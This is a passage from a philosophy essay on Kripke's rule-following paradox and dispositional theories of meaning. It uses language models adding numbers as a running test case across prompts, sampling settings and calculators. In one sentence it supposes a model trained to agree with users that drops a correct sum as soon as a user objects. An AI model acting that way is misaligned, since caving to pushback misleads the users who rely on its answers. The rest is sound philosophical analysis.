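Extending a model's context window can involve a similar choice. Engineers may apply the network's position formula unchanged to larger values, or they may compress the positions in a long text to fit the range used in training. The same weights can give different answers under the two methods. A dispositionalist who chooses the method that produces more correct sums is open to Kripke's objection. A dispositionalist can avoid the objection by specifying in advance that the formula will be applied unchanged,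 but then has to accept whatever answers result.

### Procedures and interference

The objection to Blackburn in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that using a procedure is already following a rule. That is right in the ordinary sense of "using a procedure", but the dispositionalist can drop the phrase and describe a series of causes instead. An adder in a given state, with given marks in front of her, writes a particular digit and goes into a particular next state. A washing machine goes through its cycle in this way without consulting any instructions.

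So this circle comes from the wording, and rewording can avoid it. The new wording, however, makes slips harder to exclude. Blackburn could say that someone who makes a slip has departed from her procedure, but a description of causes includes her slips, since they have causes like everything else she does. The dispositionalist needs another way to exclude them, and usually says that something interfered.

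Interfering with a system means stopping it from doing what it would otherwise do, so the account has to specify what that is. If the only reason for saying alcohol interferes is that sober people add, the account is circular. Warren's appeal to the conditions in which human thinking developed avoids this, because a biologist can describe those conditions without knowing what anybody means by "+". Boghossian also allowed that someone might establish what counts as proper functioning without begging the question.

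Appealing to interference is therefore circular only when no independent standard of functioning supports it. It is harder to establish whether such a standard can be used to distinguish addition from rival functions. It could not be used that way for the model that a developer had retrained to answer "5" to large sums. To call that retraining interference, the dispositionalist would have to appeal to what the developers wanted. This need not be circular, since the developers' intentions may well have content that does not depend on the model, but an account that relies on those intentions is no longer reductive.

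### Beliefs that distort other beliefs

Boghossian's own argument is more general. He wants to show that nobody could describe ideal conditions in the way a reductive account requires, whatever details the account had. Such an account needs a set of conditions O for which the following holds, for any speaker S and any concept R:

O → (S judges that x is R → x is R)

When conditions are ideal, S judges that something is a magpie only if it is one. The conditions must rule out every error, and their description must not mention beliefs or meanings. Boghossian argues that no description can meet both requirements.

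His example is Neil, who sees a currawong, a black-and-white Australian bird, and takes it for a magpie. Neil may make this mistake even in perfect light because he believes that magpies look like that, that all the birds in the area are magpies, or that whatever the Pope says is true and the Pope has said this bird is a magpie. With suitable background beliefs, almost any stimulus can lead to almost any judgement. The ideal conditions would have to exclude every set of beliefs that could lead Neil from a currawong to "magpie", and there seem to be endlessly many such sets.

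To exclude them without mentioning beliefs, one would have to explain in physical terms what it is to have a belief with a given content. But a theory that could do this would already have explained meaning, so it would not need ideal conditions.

Boghossian limits the argument to judgements based on perception, partly to consider the dispositional theories at their strongest, but it also applies to sums. Someone who is rested and sober may wrongly answer "115" to "68 + 57" because a calculator she trusts has just displayed that number. Michael Johnson and Jennifer Nado more recently proposed counting only the responses a speaker would give if she had all the relevant information. Berg points out that this condition also seems to presuppose content, given what Boghossian showed about beliefs.

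Removing all of Neil's beliefs would leave him unable to recognise magpies. This is the difficulty with a possible reply, that infinitely many things can be excluded without listing them, as when someone checks that a room is empty and so contains no tigers or pianos.

This answer goes further with a language model. Earlier text in the context window can mislead a model much as a background belief misleads a person. If the prompt contains a report that 68 + 57 is 115, the model may repeat the figure. A researcher can exclude all such text by requiring the input to consist only of the characters "68 + 57 =", and can state this requirement without mentioning what the characters mean. However, the requirement does not remove errors the model learned in training. If a false sum appeared often enough in the training text, the model may still produce it in reply to the bare question. Boghossian's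 argument therefore still applies to errors stored in the weights.

Another of Boghossian's objections does not depend on background beliefs. Whether something is square does not depend on anyone's ability to judge squares, so there is no reason to expect conditions in which judgements about squares cannot be wrong. Pain is different, because a person in pain may well be an infallible judge of it. A dispositional theory needs error-free conditions for every concept, so it has to assume that squares, like pain, can be judged infallibly. He grants that this will not persuade those who doubt that any property is wholly objective.

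Arithmetic seems as objective as shape, but the dispositionalist can still explain why a speaker's ideal answers are correct. On his view, those answers determine which function her "+" refers to, so she needs no special insight into numbers, just as someone who names a boat cannot get its name wrong. This doesn't solve the problem of the background beliefs, because he still has to say which answers are ideal.

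In a passage that Berg quotes, Warren cites Boghossian's argument when he explains why he does not try to exclude every possible error. His approach would be reasonable if an account could idealise without a complete list of conditions.

### Ideal gases and unlimited memory

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that it could. He was answering Kripke's complaint that nobody knows what an enlarged brain would do, but his answer applies to any idealisation that nobody can spell out completely. The ideal gas law is

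PV = nRT

where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature and R a constant. The law holds exactly only for molecules that take up no space and do not attract one another. Kowalenko (2008), in *How (not) to think about idealisation and ceteris paribus-laws*, explains that this would require a world without electrical forces, and physicists are nowhere near knowing what such a world would be like. They accept the law anyway. Fodor saw nothing wrong, then, with a law on which people with unlimited memory would, other things being equal, be able to compute m + n for any two numbers.

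Martin Kusch replied in *Fodor v. Kripke* (2005) that the gas law has three features that Fodor's law lacks. It belongs to an established body of theory, real gases come close to obeying it, and physicists can make it more accurate by removing some of the idealisation. For one mole of carbon dioxide in a one-litre container at 300 kelvin, the gas law gives a pressure of 24.6 atmospheres. Van der Waals's equation, which allows for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them, gives about 22.1, which is closer to the true figure. Nobody knows which science Fodor's law belongs to. Most numbers are far too large to use in an experiment, and for the same reason Kusch cannot see what a less idealised version of the law would look like.

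Kusch also objected to the words "other things being equal". In his view, scientists use them to protect a law from badly run experiments and random disturbances, but not from systematic exceptions. Fodor held that, other things being equal, people are disposed to think "horse" only when there is a horse nearby. This law has endless systematic exceptions, because endless combinations of beliefs can make someone see a horse where there is none.

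Kowalenko sides with Fodor. He argues that scientists may discover a law before they know the theory it belongs to, and that a more realistic description does not always give a more accurate prediction. He borrows an example in which a hundred forces act on a particle along one line. Ninety-nine of them have strength 1 and alternate in direction, and the last has strength 2. A scientist who discovers them one at a time will calculate a total that switches between 1 and 0 for ninety-nine steps, and will reach the right answer, 3 or −1 depending on the direction of the last force, only at the end. Kowalenko concludes that some idealisations are meant to isolate one component of a complicated process, not to approximate the whole.

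Systematic exceptions are also common in psychology. People who want something and believe a certain action is the best way to get it will try that action, unless one of countless other beliefs or desires stops them. Kusch recognises this difficulty and allows that a law may describe a single disposition even if the disposition never acts alone. He still rejects Fodor's law because he thinks we have no good reason to believe in a disposition to add. According to Kowalenko, Kusch's reasons are Kripke's doubts about science fiction, which Fodor had set out to answer.

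Kowalenko has the better case on scientific method. Language models even meet some of Kusch's demands. Bie and colleagues tested a formula for close carries that is a less idealised version of "the model adds" and predicts how accuracy declines.

But good scientific method does not settle what "+" refers to. A physicist can treat the attraction between molecules as a disturbance of the ideal gas law or as a term in van der Waals's equation, and little depends on the choice. Similarly, if researchers know why a model drops a carry, they can describe the cause as interference with addition or as part of the function the model computes, and both descriptions predict the same outputs. But for the dispositionalist, the model's answer is a mistake on the first description and correct on the second. Kowalenko says that Fodor's idealisation isolates "the pure dispositional state of being able to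 add", but the dispositionalist still has to explain why that state is one of adding and not of quadding with a distant threshold.

### Excluding an endless list of rivals

In the encyclopedia's entry on rule-following, Alexander Miller and Olivia Sultanescu raise a related objection to Warren. Suppose that in normal conditions Jones nearly always answers with the sum. She may mean addition and be answering correctly, but she may also mean some other function and be making mistakes. Miller and Sultanescu hold that normal conditions would have to exclude each of the infinitely many other functions she could mean. They ask how a description of the conditions could do this without including the information that Jones means addition.

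In a note to the entry, Miller and Sultanescu consider the reply that their objection confuses what a description logically rules out with what the facts it describes settle. "The glass contains H₂O" does not logically contradict "the glass contains no water", and chemists had to discover that the two cannot both be true. But the presence of H₂O does settle that there is water in the glass. The physical facts about Jones might likewise settle that she means addition, even if no description of them logically rules out the alternatives. They answer that their objection concerns how the dispositionalist chooses the description. They ask what entitles him, without presupposing that Jones means addition, to say that a description without semantic terms picks it out from the infinite range of alternatives.

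This does not show that the account is circular. If Warren's account is true, someone whose answers in normal conditions follow addition means addition. She cannot then mean another function and get nearly every answer wrong, so the description of the conditions does not have to exclude that case. Requiring it to would also defeat reductive accounts of many other things, since no list of facts about molecules contains the statement that they are water.

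Miller and Sultanescu are right that the dispositionalist must give us a reason to accept the account and the conditions it relies on, but failing to give one would not make the account circular. Their objection still applies to rival functions that differ from addition only where Jones has no dispositions. Those rivals raise the finitude problem, which would remain even if the description of normal conditions used no semantic terms.

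### The same sign and the same question

Lane looks for the circle in an earlier step. Kripke's statement of dispositionalism concerns what someone would reply if asked about "f(m, n)". It assumes that the same type of question and the same type of reply can occur many times. Wittgenstein noticed that even continuing the series 2, 2, 2, 2 raises a problem, because something has to determine what counts as writing the same figure again. No two utterances of "plus" sound exactly alike. Lane argues that Gertrude has to recognise them as the same word, which already requires her to follow a rule.

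Lane illustrates this with Martian scientists whose plus sign seems to human beings like a jumble, sometimes "+" and sometimes one of many unrelated noises. The Martians find that English speakers respond to it with the sum, and conclude that the speakers mean addition by it. Lane thinks this would be wrong, because the speakers do not treat it as one sign. Another Martian sees every numeral Gertrude writes as a version of his own numeral for zero, and concludes that her "+" refers to a function whose value is always zero.

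A dispositionalist might sort signs by their causal effects on the speaker. This handles both Martians, because nothing in an English speaker responds to the jumble as a unit, and different numerals affect Gertrude differently. Lane rejects the proposal for another reason. He says that a pupil who writes the wrong figure has made a mistake because she consciously intends to write the right one, whereas a fragile vase that fails to break has made no mistake.

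Lane's objection now depends on the claim that meaning something requires self-conscious rule-following, rather than on a hidden assumption about signs. A dispositionalist will deny that claim. The weaker condition, that signs have correct and incorrect uses, does not obviously require self-consciousness.

For a language model, the causal way of sorting signs begins with the tokeniser, which replaces each piece of text with a whole number. Two occurrences of "+" with the same number enter the network in the same form, whatever their typeface on the page, so the model does not have to recognise them as the same sign. The number alone is too narrow a test, however, because a tokeniser may give different numbers to "+" with a space before it and "+" without one, and "plus" has a number of its own. The dispositionalist can count these as one sign on the grounds that they have similar effects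 on the rest of the computation. He has to decide how similar the effects must be, but he can do this without saying what any of the signs refers to.

Replies are harder to specify without circularity, because a program that marks a model's sums needs a rule for whether "125", "125.0" and "one hundred and twenty-five" are the same answer. If its designer treats them as the same because they stand for the same number, the designer has already relied on reference. Kripke's statement of dispositionalism also relies on it, since it uses the word "denoting" to relate numerals to numbers. An account of "+" that assumes what the numerals refer to is not yet fully reductive.

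Guardo (2023) raises a parallel doubt about occasions in *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein's Challenge*, arguing that Kripke's problem never required "68 + 57" to be a new sum. He defines a function, "grus", for which x grus y was equal to x + y in the past but is always 5 from now on. Someone who has answered "125" to "68 + 57" a thousand times has done nothing that favours addition over grus. Guardo also imagines a community that has answered every possible sum, and its answers still fit both functions. Each answer manifested a disposition, so he infers that if all the answers together cannot distinguish the two functions, the dispositions cannot either.

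The obvious response is that speakers are also disposed to answer "125" in future. Guardo replies that if a speaker's dispositions include no reference to time, they have too little structure to distinguish addition from grus. If they do include it, so that she is now disposed to answer "125" if asked on her fiftieth birthday, then some state of hers must represent that day. The sceptic can then ask what makes that state represent her birthday rather than her wedding day, so the account faces the problem of content again.

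The dilemma is weaker than it looks. A glass is now disposed to break if struck next Tuesday, though nothing in it represents Tuesday. It has this disposition because its structure would make it break whenever it was struck, as long as that structure lasts. Similarly, a speaker may be disposed to answer "125" on her birthday because nothing in her responds to the date. Her disposition extends beyond the answers she has already given, so it can count against grus even if those answers do not.

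A model with fixed weights, given an input that contains no date, will assign the same probabilities to its answers today and in ten years' time. Many chatbots do receive the date as part of the prompt, and a developer could train one to answer "5" to every sum after a certain day. The model would then be disposed to respond to particular strings of characters, and a tester could discover this by changing the date. The sceptic may still say that a model which goes on answering "125" means grus and is making a mistake every time, but this is the same error problem that arises without any mention of time.

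### Circles that do no harm

Non-reductionists use semantic notions openly, since they hold that nobody can explain meaning without them. They can say that ideal conditions are those in which a speaker applies the rule she has grasped. This is not viciously circular, because it is not meant to explain what grasping a rule consists in. Such a view can still be informative. For example, the encyclopedia describes a proposal by Crispin Wright on which what a person intends depends on her own best judgement about it, and the same may hold for what she means. Wright takes the content of that judgement for granted.

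Kripke called it desperate to treat the state of meaning addition by "+" as basic, but Boghossian replies that Kripke gives no good argument against the existence of such states. However, an outside observer cannot learn from this non-reductive account which facts about a network would make its "+" refer to addition.

A dispositionalist can also avoid the circle by not trying to reduce standards of correctness to dispositions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Guardo has more recently defended a view of this kind. He thinks we should revise the notion of meaning so that it no longer requires such standards. On that view, however, nothing about the meaning of "+" would make "5" an incorrect answer to "68 + 57".

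A reductive account may also use right answers to find the ideal conditions, provided that it does not define the conditions by them. For example, a paint manufacturer might discover by trial and error which lamp lets its staff match colours correctly, and then specify the lamp by its brightness and wavelengths. The specification does not include the correct matches, although the manufacturer used them to choose the lamp. A specification is not circular if someone who did not know the right answers could apply it, and if the answers given under it could still turn out to be wrong by the standard used to choose it.

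### The engineer's answer key

Suppose an engineer tests a model on a set of sums with twenty combinations of prompt, temperature and numerical precision, and calls the highest-scoring combination the ideal setting. If by "ideal" she just means "highest-scoring", she has chosen the setting by comparing the model's answers with the results of addition. The fact that the model adds in that setting is then no evidence that its "+" refers to addition.

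A different answer key would give a different result. Suppose the model gives the sum of two three-digit numbers 97% of the time when it receives only the question, and gives the total without carries 95% of the time when the prompt asks it to imitate a pupil who never carries. The bare question is the better setting if the key is for addition, but the pupil prompt is better if the key is for addition without carrying. The method will therefore return almost any function the engineer starts with, as long as some prompt makes the model compute it.

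She could instead keep the winning combination and describe it by its exact wording, temperature and precision. That description would not be circular, because someone who could not add could still apply it. But she chose the combination from twenty because it agreed with addition, so its agreement on those sums is weak evidence of anything. New sums would be a fairer test of how well the model adds under that combination, but the results would not explain why the combination should determine what "+" refers to.

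Specifying the conditions in advance avoids this selection. The specification might require the original weights, 32-bit arithmetic, the most probable token at every step, the bare question as input, and at most 100 tokens of working for each digit. These conditions can be stated without referring to sums or meanings, but the model may perform poorly under them. With Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, the order of the two numbers affected the answers much more often at a temperature of zero than at 0.7. An engineer who chooses a temperature of zero to remove chance, then switches to 0.7 because the sums improve, is again using the correct answers to select the conditions.

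Even "more computation" and "higher precision" may not be entirely neutral conditions. Engineers regard them as improvements partly because they have raised scores on other tests, and those tests have answer keys too. A key for a translation test, for example, presupposes what the words in it mean. The account is therefore circular if ideal conditions have to explain the reference of every symbol the model uses, but not if they only have to explain what "+" refers to and the other words already have their meanings.

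The engineer could avoid answer keys by choosing the setting in which the model best predicts text it has not seen. She can measure this by comparing tokens, without interpreting them. But people make mistakes in the sums they write down, and a model that predicts their text well will predict some of those mistakes. The model may therefore add better in a different setting.

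## Why idealised dispositions should outrank actual ones

Suppose the engineer overcomes these difficulties and describes, without mentioning sums or meanings, conditions in which the model is disposed to give the sum of any two numbers. The model is still disposed to answer wrongly in other conditions, for example when a user demands an immediate answer. Those dispositions are just as real, so she has to explain why they do not also help to fix what its "+" refers to.

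Guardo argues that dispositionalists cannot explain why idealised dispositions should outrank actual ones. His argument concerns dispositions that a speaker already has, not ones she might acquire. Someone can be disposed to do you a favour if you ask politely and, at the same time, disposed to refuse it if you ask rudely. Likewise, a speaker may be disposed to answer "125" to "68 + 57" when rested and "115" when tired. Anyone who thinks that only her rested answers count needs a reason for ignoring the tired ones.

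### The privilege argument

Guardo points out that dispositionalists assume, usually without saying so, that only dispositions of a certain kind determine meaning. He argues that this assumption needs a justification, then examines the justifications a dispositionalist might offer and finds that none of them works.

On the dispositional view, as Guardo's 2023 paper formulates it, someone means addition by "+" if and only if, for any two numbers, she is disposed to answer with their sum in conditions γ, where γ stands for conditions still to be specified. Specifying "when rested" may assign a different function to "+" than specifying "when hurried", so the dispositionalist has to justify his choice of conditions.

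The idea comes from Boghossian's 1989 demand that the favoured dispositions amount to a standard, and from Anandi Hattiangadi's brief remarks in *Oughts and Thoughts* (2007). Guardo thinks later writers ignored the idea because they confused it with the more familiar problems of finitude and error.

*Katz's Good Angel Versus Kripke's Evil Demon* (Nekhaev, 2025) illustrates the argument with a long sum. A person asked for 6,578,893,478 + 8,978,993,447 drops every carry and answers 4,446,786,815 instead of 15,557,886,925. If she carries on some occasions and not on others, she has one disposition that tracks addition and another that tracks a function without carries. Unless the disposition to carry has some special status, the dispositionalist cannot say whether she made a mistake in addition or correctly computed the other function.

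### Why an exact match is not enough

Warren designed his idealised conditions so that a person's dispositions would match addition for every pair of numbers. Guardo grants, for the sake of argument, that they do. That would show only that if reference depends on these dispositions, then "+" refers to addition and people are not hopelessly wrong about how to use their own words. This removes an objection to Warren's account without giving any reason to think that reference does depend on these dispositions.

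To show the difference, Guardo drops the assumption that a theory must give our words the referents we think they have. A dispositionalist who accepts that "+" refers to a function other than addition need not worry about the finitude and error problems, since both are objections that her account assigns the wrong function. She must still explain why the dispositions she has chosen, and not others, determine what "+" refers to.

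Guardo uses an example from neuroscience to answer the suspicion that this demands more of dispositionalists than anyone demands of other reductive theories. Scientists identify the storage of general knowledge, such as the knowledge that elephants have trunks, with certain states of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. They can say what is special about the neocortex. They have evidence from brain scans and from patients with brain damage, and at least a rough idea of how its states lead people to show what they know. Guardo wants a similar account of the favoured dispositions.

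The argument does not require the view that meaning creates duties, since, as Guardo points out, it can be stated without any "ought". He also admits that one could ask why dispositions in particular should determine reference. A critic could ask a similar question about any reductive account of meaning. If nothing could count as an answer, the question would be a poor objection, but the neuroscientists' case shows what an answer might look like.

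### The man who would decay before he finished

Handfield and Bird had already raised a similar difficulty, which they call the privileging problem. They imagine Saul, whose body is disposed to decay within 200 years. On Heil and Martin's view, he is also disposed to give the sum of two numbers so large that adding them would take longer than that. He cannot do both. Lewis thought that a thing could have such opposed dispositions. Handfield and Bird are doubtful but accept this for the sake of argument.

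But Saul then has too many dispositions. Suppose his poor memory makes him forget a carry, and he answers "456" to "189 + 277" instead of "466". If any disposition to conform to a rule is enough to possess it, he possesses both the rule for addition and a deviant rule on which 456 is correct. Heil and Martin therefore need a principled reason for saying that one disposition rather than the other constitutes his grasp of "+".

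Guardo acknowledges that the two problems rest on similar intuitions, but says they differ in structure. Saul's decay acts as a fink because it prevents his disposition to add from showing itself. Guardo's pairs are dispositions to give a right and a wrong answer to the same question, which may be short. Guardo's problem is harder to avoid because people undeniably answer differently when they are tired, whereas a philosopher can deny that a person could have a disposition that her own body permanently blocks.

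### Right, ideal or standard

The obvious reason for favouring the rested dispositions, that they lead to the right answers, is circular. "125" is right only if "+" refers to addition, and on the dispositional account "+" refers to addition only if the rested dispositions are the ones that count. As Guardo points out, this amounts to saying that they are privileged because they are privileged. The dispositionalist cannot use the correctness of "125" as a premise, though he may treat it as a fact that his theory should explain.

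A less naive answer is that the favoured dispositions are those for ideal conditions. Guardo argues that such dispositions would have to match addition and be actuality-grounded, that is, rest on properties the speaker has now.

He considers three versions of ideal conditions:

- **An enlarged brain.** The speaker lives long enough to finish the sum, and her brain has all the extra matter she needs to grasp the numbers. Guardo is willing to grant that she would give the right answer, but this disposition rests on a brain she does not have.
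- **Unlimited paper and pencils.** She keeps her own brain, lives long enough and never runs out of writing materials. Her dispositions now rest on properties she has. But some speakers have incorrigible tendencies to make mistakes, and more paper will not cure them.
- **Tailored conditions.** These are whatever conditions yield dispositions that both match addition and rest on the speaker's present properties. Guardo doubts that anyone can describe them, but supposes for the sake of argument that somebody has.

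The dispositionalist now has to say why one version of ideal conditions, the tailored one, counts for more than the other two. He has a good reason to prefer it to the enlarged brain, since what a speaker means depends on her present state. His only reason to prefer it to unlimited paper is that it matches addition. If we ask why matching addition matters, he can only answer that "+" refers to addition, which is what he set out to explain.

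The dispositionalist could avoid this problem if the tailored conditions were the only ones that counted as ideal, but Guardo finds it much more plausible that there are several legitimate ways to define ideal conditions. Even if there were only one, we would still need an explanation of how the fact that conditions are ideal could make the answers given in them correct, and nobody has provided one.

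The version with unlimited paper may be more useful than Guardo allows. A dispositionalist could keep it and accept that Smith, who never carries, does not mean addition by "+". The dispositionalist would then not need to tailor the conditions to addition. But this conclusion is hard to accept, since nearly everyone thinks Smith is making a mistake. The dispositionalist would also still need a reason to rank what other people would answer on paper above what they answer in their heads.

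The last answer Guardo considers appeals to standard conditions, those in which people usually speak. These conditions occur every day, so the dispositionalist need not imagine improvements to anyone's brain. But the finitude and error problems arise in standard conditions too, so Guardo adds Warren's requirements that the dispositions be general, stable and composite. The dispositionalist must then justify these requirements as well as the choice of standard conditions.

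The composite dispositions are the weakest part of the proposal. Warren distinguishes them from complex dispositions, which a person has if she would actually work through the sum and reach the total. Guardo compares having a complex disposition to buying a house, and having only a composite one to buying the bricks. He thinks that if someone has a complex disposition to reach a wrong total and a composite disposition to give the right one, the complex disposition should carry more weight, other things being equal, because it reflects what she would actually do.

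The comparison is convincing for long sums that a person could finish but would get wrong. It is less convincing for sums she could never finish, because she has no complex disposition to give a total different from the one her composite disposition gives. Guardo notes that the dispositions she could carry through to the end cover a finite part of addition. But the lack of answers beyond that part does not contradict the answers her composite disposition gives there, so the dispositionalist only has to justify the extension.

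### What the dispositionalist can say in reply

Warren discusses Boghossian's claim that we should be able to read off a word's correct use from whatever gives it its meaning. According to Guardo, Warren's first answer resembles the claim that the favoured dispositions are right. Warren then comes closer to the privilege argument, but he seems to think that once he has solved the finitude and error problems, he can assume that dispositions to use "+" explain its meaning, and the privilege argument is an objection to that assumption.

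It also counts in favour of Warren's position that, if the dispositions he describes match addition everywhere, we can use them to find the correct answer to any sum. Blackburn defends dispositions against Kripke, but held that they could only give us standards for selecting a function and could not explain what it is to be faithful to a rule. Boghossian asks what would be left to explain once a theory had correctly specified a word's reference. He thinks a non-circular account of proper functioning might be enough to turn a description of what a person would say into a standard for what she does say.

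One of the philosophers who inspired the privilege argument thought the argument might be answerable. Handfield and Bird are also open to an answer, and suggest it might come from neuropsychology or evolution. Proper functioning gives a reason to discount what people say when drunk, since alcohol stops the brain from working as it should. It helps much less in choosing between a hurried answer and a careful one, because a healthy brain can produce both.

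A reviewer of Guardo's paper proposed another defence of Warren: explain reference first and correctness afterwards, just as physicists can explain heat by the motion of molecules before anyone explains why you ought not to put your hand in boiling water. Guardo replies that for the Italian word "rosso" to refer to red things *is* for it to be correct to apply it to those things and no others, so correctness can't be left for later. That seems right, but it also helps Warren, because if reference and correctness are the same fact, a theory that explains reference has explained correctness too. The only question left is why these dispositions determine reference, which Guardo himself regards as the heart of his argument.

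A dispositionalist could also defend the theory by how well it fits the facts as a whole, without separately justifying its choice of dispositions. We accept that water is H₂O because this explains so much about water, including why it freezes at 0°C at normal pressure and why, unlike most liquids, it expands when it freezes. Perhaps identifying reference with certain dispositions would similarly explain why people mostly agree about sums, why they call some answers mistakes and why they can rely on one another's calculations.

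Guardo accepts this standard of success but denies that dispositionalism meets it, because the theory does not explain why the favoured answers are correct. He also thinks the comparison with water is imperfect. Everyone agrees that water exists, whereas Kripke's sceptic doubts that there are any facts about reference to explain. Guardo thinks a dispositionalist has to make sense of the concept of meaning to answer that doubt, and a discovery like that of water's composition would not do this.

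The doubt about whether reference exists has less force for someone who already accepts that words refer and wants to know what makes a model's "+" refer to addition. For them, the defence by overall fit is sound in principle. But the chemists arrived at H₂O without trying to match water's freezing point. A comparable test for the dispositionalist would be to settle the idealised conditions by studying "+" and then apply them unchanged to thousands of other words. Getting the right referents would be strong evidence for the theory. However, Warren's conditions already fail for Putnam's "elm", an example Berg used against them.

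The most promising reply gives the favoured dispositions a special role in the speaker's own behaviour. Fodor proposed that meaning is determined by the dispositions that the others depend on, and that do not themselves depend on the others. Someone who calls a cow a "horse" on a dark night does so only because she also calls horses "horses". If she stopped applying the word to horses, she would stop applying it to cows that look like them. If better eyesight stopped her calling cows "horses", she would still use the word for horses.

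In the same way, slips in arithmetic often depend on adding. Someone who occasionally drops a carry would no longer produce her slightly wrong totals if she forgot how to add digits, but she could stop dropping carries and still add. A quadder's answer of "5" doesn't depend on adding in this way, because she could forget how to add and still say "5" whenever either number was 57 or more. So Fodor's test can distinguish an adder who slips from a quadder without our having to know which answers are right.

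But the test does not help with Smith, because she has no disposition to carry, so her answer of "28" cannot depend on one. Boghossian also argues that Fodor's theory faces the same difficulties as accounts based on ideal conditions. Guardo's question still applies, since one can ask why a disposition should set the standard for others merely because they depend on it.

The way people correct themselves gives a reason to rank idealised dispositions above actual ones. When a person works out a sum on paper and the result differs from her hurried first answer, she normally crosses out the hurried answer. The ranking therefore comes from her own practice, not from the philosopher. Guardo could object that her readiness to correct herself is just another disposition. But it is a disposition to use some answers to test others, and it is hard to see what more a standard would have to do.

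This reply does not settle every case, because people also correct themselves differently in different conditions. A tired person may cross out a right answer. A model whose training rewarded it for agreeing with users may abandon "125" as soon as a user objects. To discount such corrections, the dispositionalist has to rank some corrections above others, and has to justify that ranking too. Self-correction shows that the ranking need not be arbitrary, but it may not single out one ranking for every speaker.

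Nekhaev concludes that dispositions cannot fix what "+" refers to and turns to the philosopher Jerrold Katz, who held that languages are abstract objects. On this view, the sense of "57 + 68" stands in a syntactic relation to the number 125, whatever anyone is disposed to say. Speakers grasp such senses by becoming familiar with a finite number of ways of combining expressions. This gives the sum a correct answer without ranking any dispositions. But there could also be an abstract language in which "+" stands for addition without carrying, and something has to make a speaker's "+" belong to one language and not the other. If her dispositions do this, we must again ask which of them count.

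### One model in four settings

An imaginary model shows what depends on the choice. Its faults resemble those of real models, but the numbers are invented. A user asks it for

583,214,703,147 + 264,539,182,255

The sum is 847,753,885,402. If the model has to answer at once and always takes the most probable token, it writes the total from left to right and checks only one column ahead for a carry. The two numbers end in 147 and 255, so it misses the carry into the hundreds, as in the earlier example, and writes 3 there instead of 4.

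Number the columns from the right, and let a and b be the two digits in a column and c the carry into it. In addition, a column sends a carry to the next one if

a + b + c ≥ 10

The function that the model tracks when it answers at once has a simpler condition:

a + b ≥ 10

The two functions differ only when some column adds up to 9 and also receives a carry.

Now suppose the user turns on random sampling, and at the difficult place the model gives the digit 3 a 60% probability and the correct digit, 4, a 40% probability, with every other digit certain. It will give the right total 40% of the time. It gets the sum right when it writes out its working, adding one column at a time from right to left, and when it uses a calculator that stores numbers in the common 64-bit floating-point format.

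| Setting | Answer | Function it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer, most probable token | 847,753,885,302 | Addition with some carries missing |
| Immediate answer, random sampling | 847,753,885,302 (60%) or 847,753,885,402 (40%) | None, because a function has only one value for each pair |
| Written steps | 847,753,885,402 | Addition, until slips begin or the context window is full |
| Calculator | 847,753,885,402 | Addition, but with rounding of large numbers |

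Always choosing the most probable total would turn the sampled answers into a function, but it would bring back the missing carries. It would also be a poor guide to what the model usually outputs. In a sum with five such difficult places, each sampled independently, the most probable total would come up only about 8% of the time, and the true one about 1%.

The written steps and the calculator give the same answer for this sum but track different functions. The calculator's format can represent every whole number up to 9,007,199,254,740,992, which is 2⁵³. If the user adds 1 to that number, the calculator returns the same number. It resembles a machine for quaddition, though its designers made it this way to save memory.

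The simple dispositional account gives no reason to prefer any of these settings. If all of them count at once, the answers contradict each other and "+" refers to nothing. If each counts separately, the reference of "+" changes with the setting. Choosing the setting that gives the right answers would be circular, and for this sum it would not decide between written steps and the calculator.

The three versions of ideal conditions lead to different choices. An enlarged brain corresponds to a bigger network with new weights, so it gives no reason to choose any of the four settings. Unlimited paper corresponds to written steps with as much room as the model needs. The tailored conditions might also be written steps, but only if these lead to the sum at every length, and the dispositionalist would be choosing them for that reason.

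Standard conditions depend on how people use the model. If most users see sampled answers without intermediate steps, those conditions are standard, and the model's "+" may not refer to any function. A company could then give "+" a reference by changing the default setting. This is hard to believe, which suggests that the most common conditions need not be the ones that matter.

Warren would presumably prefer the answer reached through written steps, since the composite dispositions behind those steps extend to longer sums. But the immediate answer also meets his conditions for this sum, because without sampling the model always gives the same wrong total, and nothing interferes with the network. If immediate and written answers belong to different classes of situation, both dispositions are general and stable, and Warren needs a reason to prefer one. If they belong to the same class, perhaps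 neither answer has the overwhelming majority he requires.

Fodor's test may not decide the matter, because the model might lose its ability to write out steps and still give its immediate answers, which would mean those answers do not depend on the steps. The self-correction test gives a clearer result if the model behaves as a careful person does. When asked to check its immediate answer, such a model works through the columns and replaces the 3 with a 4. When shown both totals, it keeps the one that the steps support. This is a reason to rank the written steps higher that does not rely on knowing the sum.

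The same test applies to the calculator. For most long sums, the model may well abandon its own result if the calculator disagrees. But suppose it rejects the calculator's answer to 9,007,199,254,740,992 + 1 on the grounds that adding 1 to a number always makes it larger. Then its other uses of "+" limit how far it defers to the calculator.

Whether the calculator's dispositions belong to the model depends partly on what we count as the model. Handfield and Bird give the example of a pile of uranium large enough to melt down. Boron rods hang outside it, and a safety mechanism drops them into the pile if the radiation rises. The uranium alone is disposed to melt down, but the uranium, rods and mechanism together are not. Similarly, the weights alone have different dispositions from the weights together with a calculator.

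This does not settle which of the two systems fixes the reference of "+". Handfield and Bird raise the same difficulty about an ordinary pocket calculator with a ten-digit display. It seems natural to say that its processor adds any two numbers and that its display and memory merely limit what it can show, but without memory the processor may only be able to add one pair of digits at a time. We also need a reason to consider the processor alone rather than together with the memory, so choosing which disposition to privilege now requires choosing which part of the calculator to consider.

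If someone secretly replaced the language model's calculator with one that never carries, the combined system would answer "28" to "19 + 19". If the calculator's dispositions helped to fix what "+" refers to, "28" might then be the correct answer. It is more natural to say that the calculator is faulty and has given the model a wrong answer. The model's own dispositions are to send the numbers to the calculator, copy the result and perhaps reject a result that conflicts with its other uses of "+".

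The case is less clear if the developer trained the model with the calculator attached, because on a historical criterion like Warren's, the calculator would then be part of the model's normal conditions. Written steps do not raise this difficulty, because the model's own weights produce every digit of the working.

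## Whether a model's internal mechanism settles the function

Most of the accounts so far start from the answers a model gives or would give. Researchers can also study how the network produces those answers. One proposal is that an addition algorithm inside the network would be enough to make "+" refer to addition, regardless of what the model would answer in ideal conditions. Kripke also considered this proposal and rejected it.

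### Kripke's argument about machines

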